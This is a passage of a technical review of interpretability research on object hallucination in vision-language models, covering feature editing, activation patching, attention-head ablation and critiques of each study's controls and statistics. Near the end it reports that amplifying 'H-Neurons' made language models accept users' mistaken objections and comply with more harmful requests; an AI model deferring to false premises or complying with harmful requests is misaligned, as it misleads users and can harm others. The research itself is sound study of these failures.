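In the second case, the model did invent an object. A photograph shows two people with a partly hidden sheep. LLaVA's caption mentioned the sheep and no dog, but when asked whether there was a dog, the model answered "yes". A dog feature was active alongside the sheep features, and after Lyu and colleagues set it to −10, the answer became "no". Similar edits removed an invented tennis ball and fork. The invented fork was on a table full of food, where forks are common. If the encoder's fork feature was active without a fork, then the encoder, and not only the language model, associates objects that often appear together.

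ReLU activations are never negative, however, so setting the dog feature to −10 does more than remove it. It also pushes the image vectors in the opposite direction, which could turn a "yes" into a "no" even if the original error arose in the language model. Setting the feature to zero would have been the appropriate test.

Lyu and colleagues' attempts to create hallucinations also count against a simple version of their account. To make LLaVA describe a dog in a picture of birds, they had to set a dog feature to 50. In a more crowded scene, they had to set one dog feature to 500, or three together to 20 each. Most of the highly active features normally have values between 5 and 15, so a stray activation of ordinary size would usually be too weak to put a dog in a caption. It might still change the answer to a direct question, as it apparently did in the sheep example, where the caption was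 correct.

These cases are all selected examples, so they don't establish how common the mechanism is. To find out, researchers could collect every POPE question on which LLaVA hallucinates an object, along with questions about the same objects that it correctly answers "no", and compare how often the matching feature is active in each group. Setting the feature to zero in both groups would show how many of the hallucinations depend on it.

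### Amplifying what noise removes

The correction itself, Contrastive Neuron Steering (CNS), does not look for invented objects. It runs the encoder on the clean image v and on a noisy copy v′, and exaggerates the difference between their feature activations:

$$\tilde{z}=z(v)+\lambda\,\big(z(v)-z(v')\big)$$

For the always-active features, CNS sets the difference to zero. The decoder turns the new activations back into image vectors, which go to the language model. The calculation has the same form as the one in NoLan, which exaggerated the difference between the logits with and without an image.

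At the best setting, λ = 1, a feature with an activation of 10 on the clean image and 6 on the noisy one rises to 14, while a feature that noise raises from 3 to 5 falls to 1. But if the dog feature in the sheep photograph has an activation of 4 and noise lowers it to 2, CNS raises it to 6. The method strengthens whatever depends on visual detail, including a mistaken reading of that detail, so an improvement from CNS is weak evidence that stray features are the usual cause.

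In captions of up to 128 tokens, CNS lowered the share that mentioned an absent object (CHAIR_s) from 55.1% to 51.2% in LLaVA-1.5, from 57.4% to 52.2% in InstructBLIP and from 30.2% to 29.2% in LLaVA-NeXT. On AMBER, another captioning test, the share of real objects that LLaVA-1.5 mentioned rose slightly, from 51.0% to 52.4%, so CNS did not reduce hallucination merely by making the model mention fewer objects.

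On POPE, accuracy rose by about three percentage points in all three versions. These are the error counts that the reported accuracy and F1 imply for LLaVA-1.5:

| POPE version | Present objects missed | Absent objects invented |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 195 → 168 | 267 → 200 |
| Popular | 195 → 140 | 365 → 319 |
| Adversarial | 196 → 121 | 528 → 504 |

In the adversarial version, where the absent objects are those that usually accompany the ones in the picture, three quarters of the improvement came from missing fewer present objects. CNS hardly helped with false reports of objects that the context suggests. All three versions contain the same questions about present objects, so the number of misses should be about equal, as it is without CNS. With CNS, it ranges from 121 to 168. Random sampling of answers could explain part of that spread, or the settings may have differed between versions.

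*SHIELD* (2025) also edits the encoder's output, but uses noise differently. It feeds noise to the encoder to estimate which common objects the encoder tends to represent without evidence, then subtracts that estimate from the image tokens.

### Which image tokens carry an object

An edit aimed at a single object would be easier if the object's information stayed in the image tokens for its own part of the picture. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, tested this in LLaVA-1.5 with photographs of small objects that covered 2% to 4% of the image. They replaced selected image tokens with an average token, computed from 50,000 other images, and counted how many originally correct identifications became wrong. They asked for a description, put a yes/no question about the object, and asked an open question such as "What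 is on the bed?":

| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes/no | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Highest gradient scores | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Unusually large vectors | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

The tokens with the highest gradient scores are a strong control because Neo and colleagues chose them for their estimated influence on the answer "yes". The tokens in the last row mostly belong to the background. Earlier research on image encoders suggested that they summarize the whole picture, but LLaVA hardly needs them to identify an object. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same advantage of object tokens over random and gradient-selected ones in three models.

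Still, some information about an object spreads beyond its own tokens. Neo and colleagues used only photographs in which LLaVA failed to identify the object once noise covered its pixels. When they left the pixels intact and replaced the object's tokens and their neighbours, LLaVA still answered "yes" about half the time. The encoder had presumably copied evidence of the object to more distant patches before the tokens reached the language model.

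The selection of photographs also limits what the experiment can show about hallucination, because it excludes every picture in which context alone is enough for LLaVA to name the object without seeing it.

Neo and colleagues also tested a suggestion by Basu and colleagues that the last image tokens might summarize the picture. They blocked attention from all the other image tokens to the last row, and accuracy on 100 open questions did not change. But these questions only required identifying an object, while Basu and colleagues had asked for facts about it.

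Two other studies seem to disagree with Neo and colleagues about location. Kravets and colleagues used an SAE trained on text to find the image token that most strongly activated a concept such as "cat". With CLIP as the encoder and Gemma-2-2B as the language model, that token lay inside the object's bounding box only 20.1% of the time, compared with 92.7% for DINOv2. But this test considers a single token per concept, which may be a stray one that the model barely uses. Replacing a whole region and observing the answer gives better evidence of where the useful information is.

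*Where To Look?* (Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) applies activation patching inside the image encoder. The researchers added noise to a photograph, which lowered CLIP's similarity between the image and a phrase such as "the lady with the blue shirt". They then restored one token at one layer and measured the fraction of the lost similarity this recovered. Across 100 examples, the correlation between this fraction and the overlap of the token's image patch with the object's box was only 0.062. The correlation was also below 0.1 in six larger models, including LLaVA and Qwen-2.5. They conclude that a token can be causally important without lying on the object.

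The individual overlap values are hard to interpret because the measure, intersection over union, compares one small patch with the whole box. A patch entirely inside a box 20 times its size scores only 0.05. The main example, a token that recovered 71.8% of the similarity, has an overlap of 0.049, so it could lie completely on the lady. Other influential tokens did have zero overlap, and checking whether each patch was inside the box would show how typical they are.

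Patching shows that restoring a token is enough to recover part of CLIP's score, whereas Neo and colleagues tested which tokens LLaVA needs. Inside an encoder, every patch can receive information from every other, so restoring a background token in a late layer may also restore information about the object. CLIP's score also comes from one pooled vector, while LLaVA receives the patch tokens separately. The patching study did not test hallucinations, so it can't show whether the influential background tokens cause them.

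### Subtracting an absent object

Neo and colleagues could often use the logit lens to read an object's name from the object's image tokens. For large objects, an average of 23.7% of these tokens gave the correct word at the best layer, which was usually late in the language model. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the average was 6.5%.

Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, used the same kind of reading to detect and remove invented objects. For each object in a caption, they apply the logit lens to all the image tokens and take the highest probability of the object's word at any token and layer. If it is low, they treat the object as invented. They then take a vector t for the object from the language model's processing of its name, and remove that direction from every image token h whose dot product with t is positive:

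$$h'=h-\alpha\,\frac{h\cdot t}{\lVert t\rVert^2}\,t$$

With α = 1, the new token is at right angles to t. For example, if h is (2, 1) and t is (1, 0), the new token is (0, 1). A larger α turns the token away from the object. The edit reduced hallucinations in captions of COCO photographs by up to 25.7%, and Jiang and colleagues report that it preserved the models' performance.

An edit can damage real objects in two ways. The detector may mistake a small or unusual object for an invented one, and the edit then removes it. Related objects may also share part of their direction. If the vectors for "sheep" and "dog" had length 1 and a cosine of 0.5, removing "dog" from a token consisting purely of "sheep" would reduce its strength in the sheep direction by a quarter. CHAIR alone can't detect this damage because it doesn't penalize a caption for leaving out a real object.

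The detector works because the name of an invented object is hard to read from the image tokens, but if the tokens contain so little of the object, it is not obvious that they caused the model to mention it. Subtracting the direction may instead create evidence that the object is absent, which outweighs the language model's tendency to mention it. Kravets and colleagues used subtraction to make models stop reporting objects that were in the picture, so the success of such an edit does not show that the original image tokens caused the hallucination.

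### Steering the language model towards correct answers

Park, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *SAVE*, also used SAE features, but in the residual stream of the language model, where information from the image and the text has already mixed. They asked LLaVA-1.6 10,000 yes/no questions, half about objects in the picture and half about absent objects that GPT-3.5 had judged likely to appear there. For each feature j, they compared how often it was active with correct and with incorrect answers:

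$$s_j=f_j^{\,correct}-f_j^{\,wrong}$$

A feature that is active for 90% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones scores 0.7. The researchers call the highest-scoring feature the visual understanding feature. While the model writes, they add its decoder direction d_j to the state x, which becomes x + αd_j. They did the same with the feature most associated with wrong answers and with random features:

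| Direction added in LLaVA-1.6 | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 7.9% |
| Random feature (average of five) | 31.0% | 7.7% |
| Top feature for correct answers | 21.4% | 5.4% |
| Top three for correct answers | 30.2% | 7.2% |
| Top feature for wrong answers | 38.0% | 11.3% |

The random features are a better control here than in the study of CNS, because adding a feature's direction changes the model's state even if the feature was inactive, whereas setting an inactive feature to zero does nothing. The two selected features have opposite effects, which also supports the view that they causally affect what the model writes.

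The evidence does not fully support the name "visual understanding". A feature for confidence, or for easy pictures, could also correlate with correct answers. If the top features all represented visual processing, adding three of them should help at least as much as adding one, but nearly all of the gain disappeared when three were added. The larger total change may have done harm, so a fairer test would keep the total the same as for one feature and divide it among the three.

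An example suggests another explanation for the fall in CHAIR. Without the added feature, LLaVA-1.6 described a person with a hot dog, seated at a table with a can of soda and a bottle of beer. With the feature, it described the hot dog's onions and mustard and the paper underneath. The second caption mentions fewer objects of the kinds that CHAIR checks, which do not include onions or mustard. A model that describes the central object instead of its surroundings will get a lower CHAIR score even if it recognises objects no better.

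POPE is less sensitive to this change of style, and the gains on it were small. On its adversarial questions, LLaVA-1.6's accuracy rose from 85.9% to 86.4%. In Qwen2-VL, CHAIR_s fell from 40.0% to 20.2%, but adversarial accuracy also fell, from 86.7% to 85.2%. *NeuronEye* (2026) criticizes SAVE for using the same features whatever the question, and one would expect pushing the model the same way every time to cause a general shift in how it describes pictures.

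It is also unclear how much the SAE contributes. *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) steered LLaVA-1.6 to decline questions that it could not answer from the picture, using either SAE features or a direction computed from the original activations. On one benchmark, which was scored by balancing correct answers against correct refusals, the SAE version got 38.7 and the other version 38.2. On the three parts of another benchmark, the SAE version was ahead by 2.8 to 5.5 percentage points. Declining unanswerable questions is a different task from preventing hallucination, but these results suggest that SAE features are modestly better than ordinary steering at best.

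### Three places to make the correction

The main methods act at successive points on the path from the picture to the caption:

| Method | Place of the edit | What the edit changes |
|---|---|---|
| CNS (Lyu and colleagues) | Encoder output, before the projector | Strengthens features that noise weakens |
| Direction removal (Jiang and colleagues) | Image tokens inside the language model | Subtracts an object judged absent |
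| SAVE (Park and colleagues) | Residual stream of the language model | Adds one fixed direction |

The sizes of the improvements can't show which place the hallucinations come from. CNS lowered CHAIR_s by 3.9 points in LLaVA-1.5 and SAVE lowered it by 9.8 in LLaVA-1.6, but the models and caption settings differ, and SAVE may have changed the style of the captions. An edit in one place can also correct an error that began in another. In the example of the invented sink, strengthening the image's contribution would prevent the error even if the encoder had represented the bathroom perfectly and the error arose because the language model relied too much on the words.

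Researchers could separate these possibilities better by comparing the unedited image vectors of sinkless bathrooms where LLaVA hallucinates a sink with those where it doesn't. If the encoder's sink feature is more active in the first group, and setting it to zero removes the hallucinated sinks, the error begins in the representation of the image. If the feature is equally inactive in both groups, the cause must be in other image features or in the language model.

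## Hallucination traced to components of the language model

Knowing how information about a real object gets from the image tokens to the answer helps identify which parts of the language model cause it to hallucinate objects. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) used activation patching to trace this path in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*.

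### From the image tokens to "yes"

They asked the models POPE-style yes/no questions about objects that were present in 500 COCO photographs. They recorded the probability of "yes", added noise to the whole photograph to lower it, and then restored one part of the model at a time. The recovery rate (RR) is the share of the lost probability that each restoration brings back. Adding noise had made facts about landmarks unrecoverable in LLaVA, but it works for this simpler question.

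Each patch restored an attention output, a feed-forward output or the whole residual stream at one layer, for one of seven classes of position. Three classes cover the image tokens before, on and after the object. Another three cover the beginning of the question, the object's name and the words after it. The seventh is the last position, where the model produces its answer.

Attention had a strong effect at the last position in the middle layers. Averaged over 3,000 questions, attention from this position to the object's image tokens and name rose sharply around layer 15, close to layers 16 and 17, where Basu and colleagues saw information move to the end of a factual question. Early feed-forward layers mattered at the object's image tokens, middle ones at the object's name, and late ones at the last position.

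In the residual stream, the effect moved from the image tokens (layers 0 to 10) to the last position (layers 18 to 31). Much of this follows from the model's design. At the input, only the image tokens differ between the clean and noisy runs. After the final layer, only the last position determines the answer, so restoring it must recover the clean run's answer. The location of the shift, at around layer 14, is the informative part of the result.

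By the late layers, the state at the last position may encode little more than the answer "yes". To test whether it still carries information about the horse in this photograph, one could replace it with the state from another photograph, where the model also answers "yes" but to a question about a chair.

### Feeding middle-layer outputs to later layers

Li and colleagues suspected that later layers lose some of what the middle layers gather, and that this causes hallucination. Their remedy, Intermediate Representation Injection, takes the three attention layers with the highest recovery rates and adds their outputs to those of up to ten later layers:

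$$\tilde a^{l}=a^{l}+\lambda\sum_{k<l}RR_k\,a^{k}$$

Here a^k is the attention output of layer k at the last position, and λ sets the strength (0.26 for LLaVA-1.5). The method does the same for feed-forward outputs, then rescales each result to its original length. Suppose a later layer's output is (3, 0), and one middle layer has output (0, 4) and a recovery rate of 0.5. The sum is (3, 0.52), which rescaling turns into about (2.96, 0.51). The injection turns the output by about 10 degrees without changing its length.

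On POPE's adversarial questions, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.2%. The reported accuracy and F1 scores imply these error counts:

| POPE version | Present objects missed | Absent objects invented |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 408 → 215 | 93 → 92 |
| Popular | 409 → 255 | 135 → 115 |
| Adversarial | 409 → 316 | 223 → 129 |

Most of the improvement on the random and popular versions came from missing fewer real objects. On the random version, the model invented about as many objects as before. The versions share the same questions about present objects, but as with CNS, the number of misses after the intervention differs between them. Here the difference is as large as 101, too much for chance, so the settings probably varied.

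The results for captions are better evidence about invented objects. The share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 52.8% to 34.6%, while the captions became slightly longer and mentioned slightly more of the real objects (78.2%, up from 77.3%). In Qwen2-VL-7B the share fell from 24.8% to 14.2%, although accuracy on POPE rose by only half a point. (Li and colleagues swap the names of the two CHAIR formulas, but their numbers fit the usual definitions.)

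Li and colleagues also tested whether the location of the injection matters. When they restricted it to the first ten layers, accuracy on the adversarial questions was 78.5%, slightly below that of the unmodified model. With the last ten, it was 80.4%. Leaving out either the attention outputs or the feed-forward outputs lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 points, so depth matters much more than the type of component. Injecting middle-layer outputs from a different photograph would have been a useful control, because it would show whether the gain depends on what those outputs contain.

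### Two groups of sublayers in five models

All of this tracing concerned objects that were present. In their study of dual pathways, Liu and colleagues looked for components that matter when a model invents one. They asked five models 1,000 of POPE's adversarial questions each, hid the picture with noise, and restored one sublayer at a time, meaning the whole attention layer or the whole feed-forward layer of one block. They measured the effect on

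$$\Delta=\text{logit(correct answer)}-\text{logit(wrong answer)}$$

They then compared two groups of questions about absent objects, those the model had answered correctly ("no") and those on which it had hallucinated ("yes"). They assigned a sublayer to the "visual grounding pathway" if its effect was larger in the first group, and to the "hallucination pathway" if its effect was larger in the second. The difference had to be statistically significant and greater than 0.3 standard deviations. Each model had between 11 and 29 grounding sublayers and between 6 and 30 hallucination sublayers.

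Liu and colleagues report that hallucination sublayers concentrate in early layers and at both ends of the network, while grounding sublayers concentrate in the middle and late layers. The strongest sublayers do not always follow this pattern. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the three strongest hallucination sublayers are in the last tenth of the network, but the strongest grounding sublayer is the feed-forward layer of the first block. In Llama-3.2-Vision, the three strongest grounding sublayers are in the first third.

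Statistical tests showed no significant difference between pairs of models, which is the evidence for a shared pattern. But with so few sublayers per model, the tests could detect only large differences. The models' layer-by-layer effects were also at most weakly correlated, even between two sizes of InternVL3.

The sublayers in each group also appeared to carry redundant information, but effects that cancel each other could produce the same result. When Liu and colleagues restored all the sublayers of a group together, the absolute joint effect averaged only 32% of the sum of the absolute individual effects. If three sublayers have effects of +1, +1 and −1 that simply add up, the joint effect is 1 and the sum of the absolute effects is 3, which gives 33% without any redundancy. Cancellation must play some part, because between 17% and 39% of the grounding effects on correctly answered questions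 were negative.

### Why the effects change sign

On correctly answered questions, restoring a grounding sublayer pushed the model towards the correct answer on average, in all five models. The study's main finding is that restoring the same sublayers on hallucinated questions instead pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues conclude that the grounding representations in these cases have become "entrained to the model's non-visual output", and that visual evidence is neither missing nor weak.

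But in the "clean" run on a hallucinated question, the image is intact and the model's answer is still wrong. Restoring activations from that run should therefore move the model towards the same wrong answer, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

Suppose noise makes "yes" and "no" equally likely, so that Δ is 0. With the picture intact, Δ is +4 on a question that the model gets right and −2 on one where it hallucinates. A sublayer that reverses a quarter of the change that noise causes in Δ has an effect of +1 on the first question and −0.5 on the second, so the sign of its effect differs even though it reverses the same fraction in both cases.

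Dividing each effect by the total effect of the noise removes this automatic reversal, since 1/4 and −0.5/−2 are both 0.25. Liu and colleagues describe this normalization for sorting the sublayers, but they report the reversal in the effects before division. Most of the reversal could therefore come from splitting the questions by whether the answer was right. Only a change in the recovered fraction would show that a sublayer behaves differently when the model hallucinates.

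The negative effects are also hard to explain by the text alone. The question is the same in the clean and the noisy run, so a tendency that depends only on its words affects both equally and cancels out when they are compared. If restoring activations from the clean run makes "yes" more likely, something in the picture favored that answer. It could be a desk that suggests a keyboard, or an image token that wrongly resembles one.

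The name "hallucination pathway" is misleading too. A positive effect means a push towards the correct answer, so a sublayer is in this group if it pushes more towards the correct answer when the model hallucinates than when it answers correctly. The group's average effect on hallucinated questions was slightly positive in four of the five models, between +0.01 and +0.22. On correctly answered questions, it was negative in all five. These sublayers mostly seem to push against whichever answer the model gives.

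### Fewer invented objects, more missed ones

Liu and colleagues then weakened the hallucination sublayers, multiplying their outputs by 0.25 in Qwen3-VL and by 0.5 in the other models. They report that the models hallucinated 40% to 76% fewer objects, while accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points. In LLaVA, halving the outputs of all 30 sublayers lowered accuracy by 9 points, so they halved only those of the ten strongest.

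If half of the questions concern absent objects, as in POPE as a whole, the reported rates convert into counts:

| Model | Questions | Absent objects invented | Present objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 500 | 21 → 10 | 38 → 54 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 400 | 10 → 6 | 36 → 40 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 500 | 46 → 11 | 30 → 66 |
| InternVL3-8B | 500 | 39 → 14 | 19 → 54 |
| InternVL3-14B | 400 | 31 → 18 | 17 → 31 |

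(Liu and colleagues describe a test set of 400 questions, but the figures for three models fit 500 and so seem to include the 100 questions used to choose the settings. Llama-3.2's accuracy of 84.6%, for example, is impossible with 400.)

LLaVA's hallucination rate fell from 5.0% to 3.0%, a difference of four cases. Even if no new hallucinations appeared, four changes in the same direction, whether up or down, would happen by chance one time in eight. Halving only the three or five strongest sublayers raised the number of hallucinated objects from 10 to 13.

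In every model, missed objects rose by at least as much as invented ones fell, which is what happens when a model simply becomes more reluctant to say "yes". The problem doesn't show up in accuracy, because each new omission cancels an avoided invention. Liu and colleagues noticed this kind of overcorrection in a comparison method, and rejected a setting that lowered InternVL3-8B's recall from 92% to 73%. By the counts above, their own intervention lowered it from 92% to 78%. To test whether the choice of sublayers achieves anything more, one could subtract a constant from the logit of "yes" until the model invents equally few objects.

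The choice of sublayers clearly has some effect. When Liu and colleagues weakened the same number of randomly chosen sublayers in three models, hallucination rose by 0.7 to 7.2 points. But this control doesn't rule out that the sublayers they selected merely push the model toward answering "yes".

In a second control, completely removing the grounding sublayers reduced all five models to chance. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the grounding and hallucination sublayers do different jobs, but a milder intervention makes the control less convincing. Halving the outputs of the grounding sublayers, as was done to the hallucination sublayers in most models, lowered InternVL3-14B's hallucination rate from 20% to 8% on the 100 selection questions and raised its accuracy from 87% to 89%. The drop in hallucination is only about six cases, but weakening a pathway that is supposed to prevent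 hallucination should have raised the rate.

Liu and colleagues also applied the intervention, without further adjustment, to yes/no questions from AMBER. Errors about relations between objects fell by 36% to 47% in three models and hardly changed in the other two. Errors about attributes such as colour fell by 23% in Llama-3.2 and 17% in InternVL3-8B, and by little or nothing in the others. Liu and colleagues infer that attribute errors have partly different causes. But the correct answer to every AMBER question they used was "no", so a model that always answered "no" would score perfectly. The weak effect on attribute errors is some evidence against a uniform shift towards "no", unless the models were more confident in their wrong answers about attributes.

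### Attention heads that copy from the prompt

An attention layer combines dozens of heads, and some studies examine them individually. Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, examined errors that the user's own words cause. For example, they showed models a picture of three waterlilies and asked for a description of "the 4 waterlilies in the image". With up to four objects in the picture, the models usually gave the true number. With more than four, they often accepted the false number. One model, for example, described 59 cats in a picture of nine. The rate of such errors reached 80% to 90%.

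The researchers replaced the output of each head with its average and counted how often the answer switched from the prompted number to the true one. They then did this for the most effective heads together, three in Qwen2-VL and ten in each of the other two models:

| | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| False number, before | 42.6% | 56.5% | 64.1% |
| False number, random heads ablated | 37.8% | 54.6% | 58.3% |
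| False number, selected heads ablated | 1.4% | 3.2% | 10.2% |
| True number, before | 45.7% | 37.7% | 30.5% |
| True number, selected heads ablated | 77.8% | 70.7% | 70.9% |

The random heads came from the same layers as the selected ones. The effect also extended to a task that was not used to select the heads. When the prompt gave an object the wrong colour, LLaVA-OneVision's answers agreed with the prompt in 99% of cases before the ablation and 5% after. In Janus-Pro, the rate fell only from 85% to 45%.

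This is some of the best evidence that a hallucination can arise in the language model. The true count must have been available, since the models mostly output it once a few heads no longer worked normally. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL also have different vision components but the same underlying language model, Qwen2. Five of their ten most effective heads are the same, including the top two. With hundreds of heads in each model, chance would produce almost no overlap.

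Both of those top heads are in the first layer, where the words have not yet mixed with much information from the picture, so they may be passing on the literal number. The answers are consistent with this explanation, since Janus-Pro wrote the number as a digit, as the prompt did, in 44% of its answers before the ablation and 3% afterwards.

These heads matter much less when the prompt asserts nothing false. POPE accuracy stayed at 89.3% in LLaVA-OneVision and rose by one point in each of the other models. A fourth waterlily is also an unusual object hallucination, which CHAIR wouldn't count because the picture does contain waterlilies.

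### Heads that look away from the image

Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, studied captions generated without a misleading prompt. Using 200 COCO images, they ranked the 1,024 attention heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model by how much lower each head's attention to the image was at the names of invented objects than at the names of real ones. They then ablated heads one at a time, including some from outside the shortlist this ranking produced, and kept the 32 whose ablation most changed the log probability of the invented words. These heads were spread over 19 of the language model's 32 layers.

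They trained a LoRA adapter (a small addition to the weights) on these heads only, so that the model would prefer human COCO captions to its own captions with invented objects. They also lowered the logits of object names whenever g, the share of the selected heads' attention that falls on image tokens, was below 0.08. The logit drops by 10(0.08 − g). At g = 0.03, it drops by 0.5, which reduces the odds of the word by about 40%.

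On 400 new images, the number of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 148 to 92. But the average caption also shrank from 61 words to 30, and the share of real objects mentioned fell from 78% to 70%. Human COCO captions are short, so a model trained on them learns to write shorter captions as well as more accurate ones.

Sandhu and colleagues tried to rule out length as the explanation by limiting both models to 64 tokens, but the captions still differed in length, at 50 and 28 words. The share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image is less sensitive to length. It fell only from 10.7% to 9.1%, which is within the margin of error of the first figure. The logit penalty alone, which did not shorten the captions, had no significant effect on this share in the main test either.

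Their control for the choice of heads is better than most. They trained an identical adapter on 32 random heads, with the same number in each layer. On a separate set of 200 images, 40.0% of this model's captions mentioned an absent object, no better than the original model, compared with 10.0% when the adapter was trained on the selected heads. The adapter on the selected heads left 26.5% in the main test, so the two tests must have differed in more than their images. Adapting the selected heads is an effective way to change how LLaVA writes captions. As with ROME, that is poor evidence that the original error arose in those heads, and it doesn't show whether the adapter improved the model's use of the image or mainly made it write less.

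Attention to the image is an unreliable sign that a head uses the image. Chen, Li and colleagues, in *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs*, found that certain "inert" image tokens attract a disproportionate share of attention. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, therefore measure effects on the answer instead. A head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so it splits exactly into a part from image tokens and a part from text:

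$$O=O_{\text{image}}+O_{\text{text}}$$

Cheng and colleagues use gradients to estimate how much the text and image parts of each attention head contribute to the model's current answer. Suppose a head's text part raises the score of "yes" by 0.6 and its image part lowers it by 0.4. Removing the whole head would lower the score by only 0.2, because it would also discard the visual evidence against "yes". Removing only the text part would lower it by 0.6. Cheng and colleagues look for heads with such conflicts and weaken the text part where it has much more influence than the image part. They report fewer hallucinations on five benchmarks.

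The split is exact, but the second part, labeled "text", can also contain visual information. Patching by Li and colleagues shows that by the middle layers, the representations of the question's words already contain information from the picture. Weakening the text part of a late head can therefore remove visual evidence too.

### Neurons that predict wrong answers

No study seems to isolate individual feed-forward neurons behind object hallucination. Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues patched whole feed-forward layers, each with thousands of neurons, and the "neurons" that Lyu and colleagues suppressed were SAE features. The closest work concerns wrong answers to written questions.

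Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, had each of six language models answer general-knowledge questions ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For the words that gave the answer, they measured each neuron's share of its layer's output:

$$c_j=\frac{\lVert a_j v_j\rVert}{\lVert m\rVert}$$

As before, a_j is the neuron's activation, v_j its output vector and m the output of the whole layer. The measure captures the size of a neuron's contribution but not which words it makes more likely. Gao and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to detect wrong answers from these shares, with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero. They called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons. Gemma-3-4B had about 35 H-Neurons, or 0.01% of its neurons.

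Using these neurons, the classifier correctly judged 76.9% of Gemma-3-4B's answers to new questions, compared with 62.0% using the same number of random neurons. It also worked for biomedical questions. For questions about things that do not exist, it did well in most models but failed in Llama-3.1-8B, where it scored 43.1%, compared with 50.6% using random neurons.

When Gao and colleagues amplified the H-Neurons, the models generally accepted false premises, misleading passages and users' mistaken objections more often, and complied with more harmful requests. They conclude that the neurons encode a tendency to comply rather than specific errors. This tendency resembles that of a model that describes four waterlilies when asked to, although Rudman and colleagues traced that behaviour to attention heads and did not test neurons.

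Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the procedure with stricter labels on Gemma-3-4B and a medical version of that model. Detection worked again, sometimes with fewer than ten neurons. But 19 of the 22 neurons they checked had a correlation above 0.7 with neurons that the classifier had not selected. If two neurons rise and fall together, the classifier needs only one of them, and small chance differences in the data determine which one it selects. When Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on resampled data, two selections had on average only 45% to 69% of their combined neurons in common.

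Suppressing the neurons had little effect. In Gemma-3-4B, it lowered the share of correct answers from 49.6% to 47.2%, while suppressing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, so part of the drop may come from the model declining to answer more often. Either way, the neurons are useful for predicting errors, but there is little sign that the errors depend on them in particular.

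Nobody appears to have tested H-Neurons on images, although Gemma 3 accepts images as input. Results from other subjects suggest that a classifier trained on trivia would not transfer well. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained such classifiers in five models for six kinds of task, including law, finance and science. They measured how often a classifier scores a randomly chosen wrong answer higher than a randomly chosen right one, where guessing gives 50%. The figure was 78.3% when classifiers were tested on the kind of task they were trained on and 56.3% when they were tested on other kinds.
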